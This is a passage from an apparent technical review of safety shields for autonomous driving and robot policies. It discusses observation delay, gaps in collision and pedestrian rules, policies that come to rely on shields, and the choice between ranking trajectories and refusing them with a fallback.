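The robot collected over a third less treasure because of the delay, even though the shield allowed for it correctly. A faster sensor would therefore improve driving as well as safety.

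In the driving simulator Carla, each step lasted half a second. When two cars approached a junction, the shield with no delay braked continuously until the danger had passed. With longer delays, the shield braked earlier and often switched on and off, because it braked for the other car's worst possible move until later observations ruled it out. Passengers would probably find this unpleasant.

*Safety Shielding under Delayed Observation* uses a crude model of collisions, in which two cars collide whenever they are equally far from the junction. Cars on different roads therefore count as colliding when both are 60 m away, but not when one is at the crossing point and the other is 2 m from it.

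The pedestrian rule also has a gap. It forbids the car from exceeding 2 m/s within 5 m of a pedestrian who is closer to the crosswalk than the car is. The car never broke this rule, but it could hit a pedestrian at 2 m/s without breaking it.

### When the policy relies on the shield

A policy that trains under a shield can come to depend on it, as happened in the steering experiment of Ferlez and colleagues.

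A policy that relies on the shield to brake makes the car less safe, even if the shield always stays on. Suppose the policy fails to brake in one dangerous situation in 1,000, and the shield independently misses one in 1,000. Both fail in one such situation in a million. If the policy leaves all braking to the shield, the car fails to brake in one in 1,000. The two may also fail together if they use the same camera, since neither can react to a pedestrian the camera has missed. Separate sensors for the shield would reduce this risk.

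Haritz and colleagues try to prevent reliance on the shield by penalising the policy whenever the shield has to brake harder than the policy proposed, with a larger penalty the harder the shield brakes. A policy could avoid this penalty by staying very far behind the vehicle ahead, so they also reward it for following more closely. This reward leads the car back into situations where the shield has to intervene, so the engineer has to balance the reward against the penalty.

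Relative to their speed, the learned policies accelerated less than half as much as the driver that leaves all braking to the shield. This suggests that they slowed down early instead of racing towards every junction. But the car-following rule also drove smoothly without any training, so the penalty may not be the reason. Switching the shield off in simulation would be a more direct test.

Scarbro and colleagues mention that an engineer may discard a shield once the policy has learned to drive. Discarding it without a test of this kind would be risky.

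### Ranking trajectories and refusing them

Some driving programs propose several trajectories and use a network to choose the best. A network that only ranks trajectories differs from a shield, even if it ranks them by safety, because it must always pick one. If the estimated collision risks of three trajectories are 0.30, 0.40 and 0.60, the network picks the first. A shield with a risk limit of 0.01 rejects all three and uses its fallback action.

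A shield can remove unsafe actions and then rank the rest by risk. In one version of their taxiing test, Scarbro and colleagues removed every action that was unsafe in any of the possible states, then chose the remaining action with the lowest worst-case risk. The ranking improves the choice among permitted actions, but the agent still gets stuck if there are none.

Refusing every trajectory helps only if the fallback is safer than the trajectories the shield refused. The emergency brake of Haritz and colleagues is always available, but their rule does not check whether another vehicle is close behind. Model predictive shielding has a better fallback, a saved backup manoeuvre that the shield has already checked. However, that check covers only the road users that the sensors have detected or the shield has assumed might be there.
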